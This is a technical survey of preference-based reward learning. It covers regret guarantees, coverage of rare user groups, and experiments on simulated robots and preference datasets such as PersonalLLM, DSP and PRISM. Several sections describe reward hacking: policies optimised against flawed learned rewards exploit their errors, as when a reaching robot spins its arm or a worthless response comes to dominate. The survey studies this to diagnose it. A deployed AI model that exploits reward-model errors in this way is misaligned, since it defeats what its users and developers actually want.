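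The proof of the lower bound is also not specific to log T. It uses two reward functions that are hard to tell apart and shows that a learner must make mistakes under one of them until it has enough data. If diversity failed, some pairs would be arbitrarily hard to tell apart, and choosing harder pairs as T grows would give regret proportional to T by the same argument.

A real failure would need a class of reward functions that is not compact. Such a class might contain an infinite sequence of rivals, each giving a high score to a worthless response that the original language model produces more rarely than the one before. The loss gaps would shrink to zero because the comparisons almost never include these responses, yet each rival would still rank a worthless response first. A large network with bounded weights can satisfy the compactness assumption and still contain many such rivals,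 in which case γ is positive but may be extremely small.

### What the guarantee is worth to a small group

The regret in Kang's theorems is an average over the same users who supply the feedback. A user who supplies none contributes nothing to the loss or the regret, so the theorems set no limit on how badly the system serves her.

A group that supplies some data has a guarantee, but it weakens quickly as the group becomes rarer. If a rival reward function is wrong only about a group that supplies a share p of the comparisons, its overall loss gap is p times its gap within that group. The offline theorem bounds the probability of regret by 2N·exp(−cn), where n is the number of comparisons, N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class, and c is proportional to γ².

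In the knitting example, a weight of zero on stitch counts raised the expected loss on a knitting pair by 0.11. If knitting pairs make up 1 percent of the data, γ can be at most 0.0011. With two responses per comparison and centred scores between −1 and 1, the formula gives a c of at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. The bound on the probability then stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until n exceeds 500 million. For a group that makes up 0.1 percent of the data, n must exceed 50 billion.

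These figures reflect the looseness of the proof more than the difficulty of the problem. By the earlier standard-error calculation, about 51,000 comparisons would be enough to estimate the weight on stitch counts with a standard error of 0.1 if 1 percent of them were about knitting. The number of comparisons actually needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share about knitting, while the number in the bound grows in proportion to 1/p².

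### How one user's data can fill another's gap

Kang draws users and prompts independently, so a cook with a sesame allergy is no more likely than anyone else to ask about sesame. Tran and colleagues allow each agent to visit its own set of situations. Their data are behaviour rather than comparisons, but the first stage of their method has a similar form. When there are two possible actions, the log-odds that agent i takes the first one in situation s are ⟨W_i, Φ(s)⟩, where W_i is specific to the agent, like a user head, and Φ(s) is shared by all agents. The later stage, which infers rewards from behaviour, also uses how actions lead from one situation to the next.

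Suppose three agents have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The first two visit situation s, with log-odds of 0.5 and 2, but the third never does. The two observations give Φ(s) = (0.5, 1.5), so the third agent's log-odds there must be 2 × 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.5. If the second agent's vector were (2, 0) instead, its log-odds would be 1, which adds no information because it follows from the first agent's log-odds. The second entry of Φ(s), and therefore the third agent's log-odds, could then take any value. The prediction also requires the third agent's vector, so that agent must visit enough other situations to determine it.

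The number c₀ measures how well the data rule out such freedom. Let Δ_{i,s} be an error in the log-odds of agent i in situation s, and let d_{i,s} be the share of the data that comes from this agent in this situation. Then

c₀ = the smallest value of Σ d_{i,s}·‖Δ_{i,s}‖² / Σ ‖Δ_{i,s}‖²,

where both sums run over all agents and situations. The numerator is the error that training can detect, and the denominator is the total error. Without any assumption about structure, c₀ would be the smallest of the d_{i,s}, which is zero as soon as one agent misses one situation. Tran and colleagues assume that a few latent directions explain all the agents' behaviour, and they take the minimum only over errors that their estimator could make under this assumption. This is why c₀ can stay positive when some combinations of agent and situation never occur. If the agents who visit a situation do not span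 the latent directions, c₀ is zero.

Small values of c₀ are normal. If 100 agents each visit 100 situations equally often, every d_{i,s} is 1/10,000, and so is c₀. The value of c₀ is informative only when compared with its value under even coverage.

The main theorem bounds the total error in the log-odds by a quantity whose leading term is proportional to

(1/c₀) · √(kνL/n),

where n is the number of observations, k limits the number of latent directions, ν depends on how concentrated the data are on particular agents or situations, and L is a logarithm of the size of the problem. Halving c₀ doubles the bound, and developers would need four times as much data to make up for it. When c₀ is zero, the bound is infinite for any amount of data. Regret in a changed environment has a bound proportional to this error, multiplied by a factor for how strongly errors affect the situations that agents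 reach there.

How a rare type of agent affects c₀ depends on which other agents visit the same situation. Suppose 99 percent of the visits come from agents with the vector (1, 0) and 1 percent from agents with (1, 1). The average of W_i W_iᵀ over these visits, which is Kang's G calculated for a single situation, has a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.01, so only about a hundredth of the squared error along the worst direction counts in training. A population can therefore be diverse overall and still leave one kind of request uncovered if everyone who makes that request wants the same thing.

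With high probability, the guarantee holds for every agent at once, so it limits tail regret at any fraction, including the regret of the single worst-served agent, as long as that agent supplied some data. However, c₀ counts errors whether or not they affect a decision, so a value of zero removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that anyone receives a worse outcome. The proof also requires a finite set of situations and known dynamics. Tran and colleagues did find support for the mechanism in an experiment where they deleted data along a chosen direction.

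### Low training error and high regret

Developers stop training with some error remaining, so they also need to know what a given error guarantees. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., ICML 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. It also proves that for any fixed level of error there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model reaches that level and the policy optimised against it still has high regret.

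The two results are compatible because how low the average error must be depends on the data. If every available response has a probability of at least m in the data, and the average absolute error is ε, then no score can be off by more than ε/m. The regret from choosing the top-scoring response is therefore at most 2ε/m. If m is one in 10,000, this bound keeps regret below 0.1 only when the average error is below 0.000005. Language models can write so many different responses that m is practically zero, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for them.

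Fluri and colleagues find that the problem persists when developers penalise departures from the original language model. Under the usual form of this penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. Suppose a worthless response appears once in 10,000 samples and its score is 10 too high, while every other response scores zero. This error adds only 0.001 to the average absolute error. With β = 1, it multiplies the response's weight by about 22,000, and the optimised model gives the response 69 percent of the time. With β = 2 the figure is 1.5 percent, but the stronger penalty also limits how far the model can improve elsewhere. If the error affects only prompts from a family that makes up 1 percent of use, it adds 0.00001 to the average.

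These results show that poor coverage can coexist with high regret. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much data can be needed when coverage is poor. The paper assumes one reward for everybody and Bradley–Terry choices, and it measures how much the features of a language model's responses to the same prompt vary. Its coverage number C is the smallest number such that, in every direction, the target model's responses vary at most C times as much as the original model's. If the target model's responses vary 100 times as much along one direction, C is at least 100.

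The resulting lower bound applies to every method that learns only from comparisons of the original model's responses. On the hardest problems in the class that Kim and colleagues construct, the expected error in the weights is at least proportional to √(dC/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and C is the largest value for any starting model within a given distance of the target. The number of comparisons needed to reach a given error therefore grows in proportion to C. These problems have a single prompt and an original model that seldom produces the responses that matter. The bound concerns errors in the weights and in the distribution of responses, so it doesn't by itself show that the top-ranked response is wrong.

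Kim and colleagues also prove that sampling new comparisons from the updated model shrinks the error exponentially over rounds, provided each batch is large enough. Each update improves coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. But the prompts in every batch come from the same distribution, and every label depends on the same reward, so this sampling widens the range of responses that people compare without bringing in new users or more requests of a rare kind.

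The coverage number C can also fail to reflect how rare a task is. If responses vary along a direction in only 1 percent of prompts, the variation along it shrinks by the same factor for the original model and the target model, so C stays the same. Rarity instead affects a separate assumption, that the target model's responses vary by at least λ in every direction. If features have length at most 1, λ can be at most 0.01 in this case.

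### When weak directions matter

In *Sharp Regret Bounds and a Task-Covariance Correction for Spectral Representation Learning*, Tang, Tan and Han (2026) work out when it is safe to keep only the strongest directions in the data. They study encoders that learn without labels from two altered versions of each image. Such an encoder keeps the k directions along which the two versions depend on each other most strongly, and later tasks fit a linear function to what it kept. The theorems do not cover reward models, but a reward model on top of a pretrained network is in a similar position, since its training starts from features that a different objective selected.

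In the simplest case, the value of keeping a direction is its strength multiplied by the average weight that tasks put on it. Regret here is the fraction of the best achievable average value that the encoder loses. Suppose two directions have strengths 1 and 0.9, and an encoder with room for only one keeps the first. If the average weights are 1 and 3, it gets a value of 1 when it could have had 2.7, so its regret is 63 percent. If the weights are reversed, its regret is zero, even though the weights are just as uneven. Regret is also zero with weights of 1 and 3 if the second direction's strength is only 0.1, because that direction would need more than ten times the first one's weight to be the better one to keep.

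Tang and colleagues turn this into general bounds. Let κ be the ratio of the largest task weight to the smallest over all directions. The loss is at most 1 − 1/κ, or two thirds when κ is 3. It reaches that limit when the kept directions are no stronger than the next k and the tasks favour the discarded ones. Then no k features chosen without knowing the tasks have a better worst case. A clear drop in strength after the last kept direction improves the guarantee. If δ is that drop relative to the strongest direction, the loss is at most k(κ − 1)²/(4δ). For k = 1, κ = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 2 percent, compared with 17 percent without the drop.

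The task weights are averages, however, so a rare task barely affects them. Suppose 99 percent of tasks need only the first direction, 1 percent need only the second, and the two directions are equally strong. The average weights are then 0.99 and 0.01, and an encoder that can keep only one direction should keep the first. Its regret is zero by this definition, even though it discards the only direction the rare tasks need. To protect those tasks, developers would have to calculate the loss separately for each family of tasks.

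### Which assumptions language-model training breaks

The theorems share several assumptions, some of which conflict with how developers usually train reward models. The judgements in the last column of the table are based on how that training works, not on measurements.

| Assumption | Results that use it | In reward-model training |
|---|---|---|
| The truth lies in the class of models being fitted | Kang; Tran and colleagues; Kim and colleagues | Unknown, and hard to check for rare groups |
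| Choices follow a logistic or softmax rule | Kang; Tran and colleagues; Kim and colleagues | Broken by systematic habits, such as picking the longer answer |
| The learner finds the exact minimum of its training objective | Kang; Tran and colleagues; Kim and colleagues, for the learning guarantees | Only approximated in large networks |
| The data record who made each choice | Kang; Tran and colleagues | Not used when one score serves everybody |
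| The users who supply data are the users who count | Kang; Tran and colleagues | Broken when new kinds of user arrive after training |
| The best response wins by a fixed margin | Kang | Broken by near-identical responses |

Not all of these failures hurt rare groups in particular. Kang defends the fixed margin as a convention that treats imperceptible differences in quality as ties, and choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal responses does a user almost no harm. Inexact optimisation affects both common and rare users, though the loss penalises errors less when they affect few comparisons.

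Pooling the labels is more harmful, because the learner cannot estimate a separate head for each user without a record of who chose what. The theorems on user diversity then no longer apply.

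## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Regret is the difference between two true rewards, and we can't observe either one for real people. To calculate the allergic cook's regret, we would need to know how much she values every recipe the system could have shown her. Researchers who want to measure regret exactly therefore build small simulations in which they specify each user's reward, generate choices from it, and hide it from the learner until the evaluation.

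In a simulation, experimenters can also remove coverage of one direction from the data and leave everything else unchanged. In a real data set, the comparisons along a poorly covered direction may also be harder to judge or come from less careful labellers, so poor coverage is only one of several possible causes of any large errors the model makes there.

### High test accuracy and failed behaviour

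In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robots. One moves an arm to a target, one feeds a patient with a spoon, and one scratches an itch on a patient's arm. They recorded movements of varying quality, used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of them, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model. They then trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

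| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the robots trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the robots trained on the true reward, even though the latter were more successful at the task. The problem was therefore the learned reward, not the optimiser.

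The feeding robot's mistake resembles the locked features in the recipe example. In most of the recorded movements, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. On that side of the face, the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position shrink together, so the comparisons barely distinguish them. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference. That difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it. The test pairs came from the same kind of movements, so they could not reveal the error.

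In the reaching robot's training data, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with reward, and the reward model gave it a small positive weight. This weight has little effect on how ordinary movements compare. But optimisation led the arm to fold up and spin at speeds far outside the training data, where the small weight was enough to produce a high score without the arm ever reaching the target.

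Tien and colleagues also added several kinds of noise to the simulated labels. Some of the resulting reward models reached a validation accuracy of 99.5 percent but led to worse behaviour than models that had learned from less data and reached 98.5 percent. In another feeding experiment, they gave the reward model no information about the food. The robot trained on this reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4 percent of the time. A robot trained on the true reward, also without this information, succeeded 99 percent of the time. The missing information therefore prevented the reward model from learning the right reward, even though the robot didn't need it to do the task.

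These experiments have one true reward per task and no groups of users, so they show how an unidentified direction can ruin behaviour, but not which users it harms. The explanation of the feeding failure is based on inspecting the data and the learned reward afterwards. Deliberately changing the coverage gives stronger evidence about the cause.

### Removing one direction while keeping the amount of data

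Tran and colleagues made that change in simulated worlds where several agents pursue different rewards. Their theory predicts that training barely penalises errors along a direction with little coverage. Coverage is the squared component of the visiting agent's vector along that direction, summed over all visits to a situation.

To test the prediction, they picked a set of situations, found the best-covered direction in each, and deleted observations of the agents who contributed most to it. They increased the number of deletions step by step and refitted the model. In a second set of situations, the controls, they deleted the same number of observations without regard to which agents these came from. In a third set, the placebos, they deleted none.

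An example with invented numbers shows what the controls are for. Suppose each situation has 100 visits, 60 by agents with the vector (1, 0) and 40 by agents with the vector (0, 1). The targeted deletion removes 40 visits by the (1, 0) agents, and the control deletion removes 40 visits from the two groups in proportion to their visits.

| Situation | Visits left | Coverage of direction 1 | Coverage of direction 2 |
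|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted deletion | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Control | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Placebo | 100 | 60 | 40 |

If only the amount of data mattered, errors would grow equally in the targeted and control situations. If coverage matters, the error along direction 1 should grow by about 73 percent under the targeted deletion and 29 percent in the control, because standard errors shrink with the square root of coverage. The error along direction 2 should grow by 29 percent in the control and not at all under the targeted deletion. The placebo situations show how much errors change just because the whole model has been refitted on less data.

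The more observations Tran and colleagues deleted, the larger the error along the targeted direction became. When they subtracted the change in the control situations from the change in the targeted ones, most of the remaining difference was in the targeted direction, with little in the others. The amount of data can't explain this difference, because the control situations lost just as many observations. They show the size of the effect in a plot and give no numbers for it in the text.

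This is the most direct evidence that coverage of a direction matters separately from the number of observations. But the experiment starts from the best-covered direction in each situation, whereas a rare group depends on directions with weak coverage. The square-root rule suggests that deletions do more harm to weakly covered directions. Removing 8 visits from a coverage of 60 raises the standard error by 7 percent, while removing 8 from a coverage of 10 more than doubles it. The deletion test does not check this extrapolation. It also measures errors in what the model learned about the agents, not regret, so it does not show whether anyone would have received a worse outcome.

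### From an error to a loss for the user

A separate experiment by Tran and colleagues does measure outcomes, in a simulated recommender system with eight users and four topics. At each step a user chooses one of ten items or skips them all. Four users like a single topic, and the other four like a half-and-half mixture of two. A user loses all interest in a topic for the rest of the session after five to eight clicks on it, depending on the topic. There are 6,561 combinations of click counts, and a user reaches only some of them because of her habits.

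The researchers then made each user's favourite topic increasingly scarce among the items offered. A user who can't find her favourite clicks on other things and reaches combinations of clicks that her own data don't include. The off-support mass is the share of time she spends in such situations. Because this world is small, the researchers could calculate the best possible behaviour for every user and express each method's return as a percentage of the optimum. The shortfall from 100 percent is the relative regret.

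The paper's own method combines shared features with separate weights for each user. Its return stayed roughly flat as off-support mass grew. The estimated gain was 2.6 percentage points for every additional 0.1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −3.2 to 8.3. Two established methods, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, lost 17.1 and 17.6 points for every additional 0.1. At that rate, a user who spends a fifth of her time in unfamiliar situations would lose about 35 points.

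Before the frequency of the favourite topic changed, IQ-Learn was competitive with the shared-feature method, and so was behaviour cloning, which copies what each user did in the past. A developer who tested the methods under those original conditions would have had little reason to expect their returns to diverge.

Collecting more data from the same users narrowed the gap between the two methods only where those users eventually reached new kinds of situation. Tran and colleagues measured the correlation between learned and true rewards in situations that a user had never visited but others had. In the recommender, going from 100 to 10,000 decisions per user raised this correlation from 0.13 to 0.29 for the method that learned a separate reward for each user, and from 0.40 to 0.72 for the shared-feature method. In a simulated driving task, the method with separate rewards reached 0.77 with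 10,000 decisions, close to the shared-feature method's 0.84. Drivers eventually came across most kinds of situation, while the recommender's users kept to their habits however long the researchers watched them.

The recommender was also the only environment in which the researchers tested changed conditions. In the driving task and a navigation task, ordinary behaviour already revealed the features that determined the reward. Poor coverage of a situation harms only users who encounter it, and plausible changes to these two environments did not move the agents into unfamiliar situations as cleanly as in the recommender.

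### Populations with nothing missing

In the recommender and the other two worlds, Tran and colleagues chose the agents' weights so that together they span all four underlying reward features. Kang's simulations of personalised reward learning also start with a population that covers every latent dimension, with 10 users and 10 dimensions. Each user has 100 possible requests and 100 candidate responses. In every round, a random user makes a random request and compares two responses.

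Kang ran this experiment once at each of three settings of how strongly the learner favours high-scoring responses, for 400,000 rounds each. Total regret rose early and then almost stopped growing. At the middle setting, it was 40,630 after 200,000 rounds and 40,902 after 400,000. At the setting that favours high scores least, the learner made its last mistake in round 102,781. These results fit the theorem that total regret stays finite, though no finite run can prove that regret has stopped for good. Kang calls the runs a "qualitative sanity check".

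Total regret reveals little about individual users. At the middle setting, 272 units of regret accumulated in the second half of the run. Every mistake in this world adds at least 1.003 units, so there were at most 271 mistakes in 200,000 rounds. There are only 1,000 combinations of user and request, so each comes up about 200 times in that many rounds. A single combination that the learner got wrong nearly every time could account for all of that regret. One user would keep getting a bad answer to the same request while the curve of total regret looked flat.

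To check that the population was diverse enough, Kang calculated a diagnostic from the variation in user heads and the differences between the two best responses in the hardest cases. The diagnostic was 17.46, but it sums contributions from all directions, so it could be well above zero even if the users did not vary at all along one of them. The smallest eigenvalue of the users' second-moment matrix, 3.05, is better evidence, because a positive value means that every direction mattered to at least one user.

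The theorem also assumes that every response a user compares comes from the learner's current policy, but in the simulation one of the two responses was a candidate chosen uniformly at random. This helped the learner because every candidate kept appearing in the comparisons, even after the learner had given it a low score.

A second set of simulations used comparisons collected in advance, with 10, 50 and 100 users. Average regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of comparisons in all three populations. The smallest eigenvalue was 0.12 with 10 users and 22.8 with 100, so the weakest direction had far better coverage in the larger population. But a larger population also has more user heads to estimate and more requests to answer, so differences between the curves can't isolate the effect of diversity.

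The populations in these runs are all diverse, so the runs don't show what happens when a population isn't. Testing that would mean training the learner on users who all give zero weight to one direction, then adding a user who gives it nonzero weight. Tran and colleagues ran part of this test. They learned the shared features from one group of agents, froze them, and estimated only the personal weights of agents who arrived later. Enlarging the first group from 8 to 128 agents raised the correlation between the newcomers' estimated and true rewards by about 0.15 in situations the newcomers had not visited. But more agents usually bring both more data and more variety, and the experiment did not vary these separately.

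### Disagreement with complete data

When groups want different things, a single score can fail even if the data includes every group and covers every direction. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts, and their choices matched their group's preference 80 to 85 percent of the time.

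The researchers fitted one reward model to all the comparisons, then sorted the comparisons into three clusters and fitted a separate model to each. They tested both approaches on held-out raters.

| Group | One model for everyone | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

Both approaches used the same comparisons, so the data already contained information about each group's taste. Separating the raters made that information usable but could not have made up for missing comparisons.

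The three groups have the same number of raters, so the experiment can't show the effect of being outnumbered. Gopinadh and colleagues nevertheless call Mode 1 the majority and interpret the result as a majority dominating two minorities. They also describe the setting as free of noise, although the raters depart from their group's taste in 15 to 20 percent of cases.

The pooled model's overall accuracy of 46.9 percent, slightly worse than guessing, is a further problem for this interpretation. Reversing every score would raise the accuracy to 53.1 percent, so the model did not find the best compromise between the three groups. It may have learned very little that carried over to new raters, or the result may be bad luck in a small test.

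The test was small. Holding out a quarter of the raters leaves about 240 comparisons, or roughly 80 per group, so each group's accuracy has a standard error of five to six percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points, but each gap has a standard error of seven or eight points. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9 to 67.9 percent, which is much more than the likely sampling error. Part of this rise comes from extra information, because choosing one of three models for a new rater requires knowing something about her taste, which the pooled model doesn't use.

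Tran and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, although they studied behaviour rather than labelled pairs. They fitted one common reward to all eight recommender users and measured its correlation with the users' true rewards in situations the users had not visited. The correlation was 0.01 with 100 decisions per user and zero with 10,000. Extra data did not help, as one would expect when a single reward averages conflicting tastes. The shared-feature method, which records who made each decision, reached 0.72.

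### What language models add

These experiments do not measure how often such failures happen in language models, because the designers of these worlds chose how many latent directions there were and who cared about them. Tran and colleagues say that validation on real behavioural data has yet to be done.

Pretraining is one reason the size of the effects may not carry over to language models. The robots' reward models were networks with two small hidden layers, trained only on the robot comparisons. A language model's reward model starts from a network pretrained on a great deal of text, which may already represent allergen warnings even if no training comparison contains one. It might then generalise sensibly from related comparisons, such as those about other safety warnings. But it can also draw on far more properties that happen to go along with good answers, and some of these may mislead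 it as joint speed misled the reaching robot. Experiments in the small worlds can't show which effect is stronger.

The simulated choices are also unusually regular. In Kang's runs they follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with no habits such as picking the longer answer. Each request has 100 candidate responses, and the comparisons can eventually include all of them, whereas no set of comparisons could include everything a language model might write. Only Gopinadh and colleagues work with text, and they score candidate answers without using the scores to train or steer a language model. Their results therefore leave out the effect of selection, which greatly worsened the robots' performance.

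None of these experiments varies how rare a group is. Kang's ten users arrive equally often, the three groups of raters are the same size, and each robot has a single reward. To test the effect of rarity directly, experimenters could hold the total number of comparisons fixed, lower the share of simulated users who care about one direction from, say, 10 percent to 0.1 percent, and report those users' regret alongside the average. They would still have to choose the direction themselves. For a deployed language model, nobody has a complete list of the properties that matter to some user, so nobody can be sure which simulated users to include.

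## Accuracy gaps measured on preference datasets

Researchers can't observe regret for real people, so studies of preference datasets usually report accuracy on held-out comparisons instead. When a dataset records who made each comparison or what kind of task it concerns, researchers can calculate accuracy for each group and look for gaps.

### Users whose preferences have little support

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in two datasets that combine text from language models with simulated users. In the first, PersonalLLM, each prompt comes with eight responses and the scores that ten existing reward models gave them. Each of the 100 simulated users is a set of weights on those ten scores. For each prompt, a user prefers the response with the highest weighted score to the one with the lowest. Each user has 20 training comparisons and 20 test comparisons. A user's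 support rate is how often the other users would make the same choices, and the 15 users with the lowest support rates form the minority.

In the second dataset, DSP, each prompt has five responses in different styles, and each of 500 users always prefers the same style. Sixty percent of users prefer the academic style and 25 percent the business style. The entertainment, literature and normal styles are each preferred by 5 percent, and these users form the minority. Each comparison pairs a response in the user's preferred style with one in another style, chosen at random from the other four.

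| Reward model | PersonalLLM, all | Minority | Majority | DSP, all | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 83.2% | 56.7% | 87.9% | 71.7% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 81.3% | 50.3% | 86.7% | 70.2% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 80.6% | 34.0% | 88.8% | 71.6% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 86.5% | 70.3% | 89.3% | 77.1% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| PAFO | 88.7% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 78.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

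The plain model gives a response the same score for every user, while the other four also use information about the user. VPL and GPO infer a representation of the user's tastes. P-RLHF learns a vector for each user and feeds it to the network along with the text. PAFO is the paper's own method.

Overall accuracy reflects the minority's share of the test. If that share is m, the plain model's results on PersonalLLM imply

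83.20 = m · 56.67 + (1 − m) · 87.88,

so m = 4.68/31.21 ≈ 0.15. The DSP figures give the same share. Zhao and colleagues fixed it at 15 percent in both datasets, so it isn't an estimate of how many real users have unusual tastes.

On DSP, the plain model gets only 31.5 percent of the minority's comparisons right, while random guessing would get about 50 percent. The model therefore usually ranks responses in the opposite order to these users' preferences.

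The design of the dataset explains this result. Only users who like the academic or the literature style compare the two, so the academic style wins 60 of every 65 such comparisons. In general, style i wins a share p_i/(p_i + p_j) of its comparisons with style j, where p_i is the share of users who like style i. The Bradley–Terry model reproduces these shares exactly if each style i has the score log p_i. A single score that fits this population perfectly therefore ranks both majority styles above the three minority styles, which tie. It is wrong on the half of a minority user's comparisons that involve a majority style and right by chance on half of the rest, so its accuracy for her is 25 percent. More comparisons of the same kind would push the minority's accuracy towards 25 percent, not 50. The low accuracy comes from disagreement between users, even though the data cover every style.

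Information about the user doesn't necessarily improve accuracy for the minority. On PersonalLLM, GPO is slightly more accurate than the plain model on the majority (88.8 percent against 87.9) but much less accurate on the minority (34.0 percent against 56.7). The test has 1,700 majority comparisons and 300 minority ones, so GPO gets 16 more right for the majority and 68 fewer for the minority. The majority's gain is about the size of its sampling error, but the minority's loss is much too large to be due to chance.

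Overall accuracy falls with GPO here, from 83.2 to 80.6 percent, because the minority is fairly large. If the minority were less than 4 percent and accuracy within each group stayed the same, GPO would have the higher average. At 1 percent, GPO would score 88.3 percent overall and the plain model 87.6, so a developer who chose by overall accuracy would pick GPO even though it is far worse for the minority.

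The PersonalLLM results also give a lower bound on how often the model's choices would cause regret, because each comparison is between a user's best and worst response out of eight. A model that scores the worst response above the best can't select the best from all eight. The plain model makes this error on 43 percent of the minority's test prompts and 12 percent of the majority's, so at least those shares of requests would cause some regret. Accuracy doesn't measure how much.

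Zhao and colleagues also fitted a line relating a model's accuracy for each user to that user's support rate. On PersonalLLM, the plain model's accuracy rises by 0.77 points for each additional point of support. Some of this is expected, since a single score fitted to all users will suit those who agree with most others. The slightly steeper slope for GPO, 0.80, is more surprising because GPO has information about each user.

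### Combining specialist models

PAFO trains a reward model in three stages. Developers first train a personalised reward model on all the data, which in practice suits the majority. They then make a specialist by training a copy further on only the minority's comparisons. Finally, they train a single model to imitate the first model on majority comparisons and the specialist on minority ones. This final model learns to match how much higher the model it is imitating scores one response than the other, and it also learns from the original labels. Training requires knowing which group each user belongs to, but the finished model needs only the user's identity and some of her earlier choices.

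Compared with the plain model, PAFO raises minority accuracy by 18.3 points on PersonalLLM and 43.0 points on DSP. Most of this gain comes from P-RLHF, the personalised model it builds on, which alone adds 13.7 and 38.2 points. The specialists and the imitation step add another 4.7 and 4.8. On PersonalLLM, those 4.7 points are 14 comparisons out of 300, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points if the two results are treated as independent. On DSP, the difference is about three standard errors. PAFO's majority accuracy is also slightly higher than P-RLHF's on both datasets. Giving minority comparisons more weight in training achieves nearly the same minority accuracy as PAFO, with 73.3 percent on PersonalLLM and 72.7 percent on DSP, but its majority accuracy on DSP is two points lower than P-RLHF's.

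The specialists' results show more about the cause of the gap than PAFO's do. The specialists reach 86.7 percent accuracy on the minority's test comparisons in PersonalLLM and 82.7 percent in DSP, after further training on comparisons already used to train the first model. The training data therefore already contained the information about the minority's tastes. In DSP, the minority's three styles compete with each other, so a score that ignored the user could reach at most 75 percent for the minority. The DSP specialist must therefore also score responses differently for different users.

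The specialists do badly for majority users, with accuracy of 74.5 percent on PersonalLLM and 49.4 percent on DSP. To serve both groups, a model has to identify which group a user belongs to. When Zhao and colleagues trained the final model to imitate the first model on all comparisons, including the minority's, minority accuracy stayed within about a point of P-RLHF's, so the improvement depended on using the right teacher for each group.

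Neither dataset uses real people's preferences. PersonalLLM draws each user's weights over ten reward models from a distribution so uneven that nearly all the weight falls on one model. The expected sum of a user's squared weights is 0.99, where 1 would mean relying on a single model. The 100 users therefore have about ten distinct tastes, each shared by roughly ten users. The minority probably consists of users whose reward model disagrees with most of the others, so its members are unusual in what they prefer, not in how few users share their taste.

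In DSP, the tastes are invented, but the minority styles really are less common. But its users are perfectly consistent, and every comparison is about style. Zhao and colleagues did no human evaluation. They repeated their tests with minorities of 10, 15 and 20 percent, and PAFO beat P-RLHF each time. On PersonalLLM, though, changing the percentage only moves the cut-off between the groups and doesn't make anyone's taste rarer.

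### Individual differences among real annotators

Two large datasets record which person made each choice. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, mostly on prompts that touch on values. Community Alignment covers 15,000 people in five countries. If personal tastes affect these choices in a way a reward model can learn, giving the model separate weights for each person should improve its predictions of that person's held-out choices.

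Eldagla and colleagues tested this with Reward Basis Decomposition. They froze an existing reward model, took response features from it, and learned a few directions that all users share. Each user's weights on these directions are the population's weights plus a personal deviation. Training penalises large deviations, so a user's weights differ from the population's only as far as her choices justify. Measuring accuracy again with all deviations set to zero shows how much personalisation contributes.

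On Community Alignment, removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across runs. Removing the penalty on the deviations didn't change this result, nor did restricting the test to people with at least 200 comparisons. On both datasets, a person's own weights predicted her choices no better than the weights of another person chosen at random. But the shared direction improved on the original reward model, raising accuracy on held-out comparisons from 63.6 to 70.5 percent in one test on Community Alignment and from 59.0 to 63.3 percent on PRISM.

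Personal weights didn't help new users either. The researchers fitted the model to 140 people from Community Alignment, then learned only how the weights of 60 others deviated from the population weights. Accuracy was 65.4 percent with five comparisons from each new user and 66.1 percent with 50, compared with 66.6 percent when everyone got the population weights.

These people's tastes may differ little, or their choices may be too inconsistent for the differences to help with prediction. There could also be real differences that the data or the method can't reveal. Eldagla and colleagues ran two checks of whether their method could find differences known to exist. In a synthetic population of 60 users with strongly conflicting tastes, personal weights reached 91 percent accuracy and a single shared direction reached 52 percent. They also altered PRISM's response features so that two groups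 of users had opposite preferences along a chosen direction. With only 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent.

These checks make it unlikely that the method missed a strong, widespread split of this kind in PRISM. They are much less informative about a rare taste. In the altered data, every user belonged to one of the two groups, so all the comparisons helped to identify the direction. If 1 percent of the 1,029 PRISM users in the test shared a taste, that would be about ten people. At 15 comparisons each, they would supply about 150 comparisons for finding one direction among 4,096 features.

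Even if the method found a rare taste, average accuracy would barely change. The Community Alignment test used 200 people, so a taste shared by 1 percent of them would belong to two people. If personal weights raised accuracy for those two by 20 points, average accuracy would rise by about 0.2 points, no more than the normal variation between runs. Rare tastes are even harder to find because the researchers kept only English comparisons and people with at least 50 usable ones.

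The features may also miss what a small group cares about, because they come from a reward model trained on many people's pooled judgements. Eldagla and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to what the method can recover with these features and data, and don't claim that individual preferences are absent.

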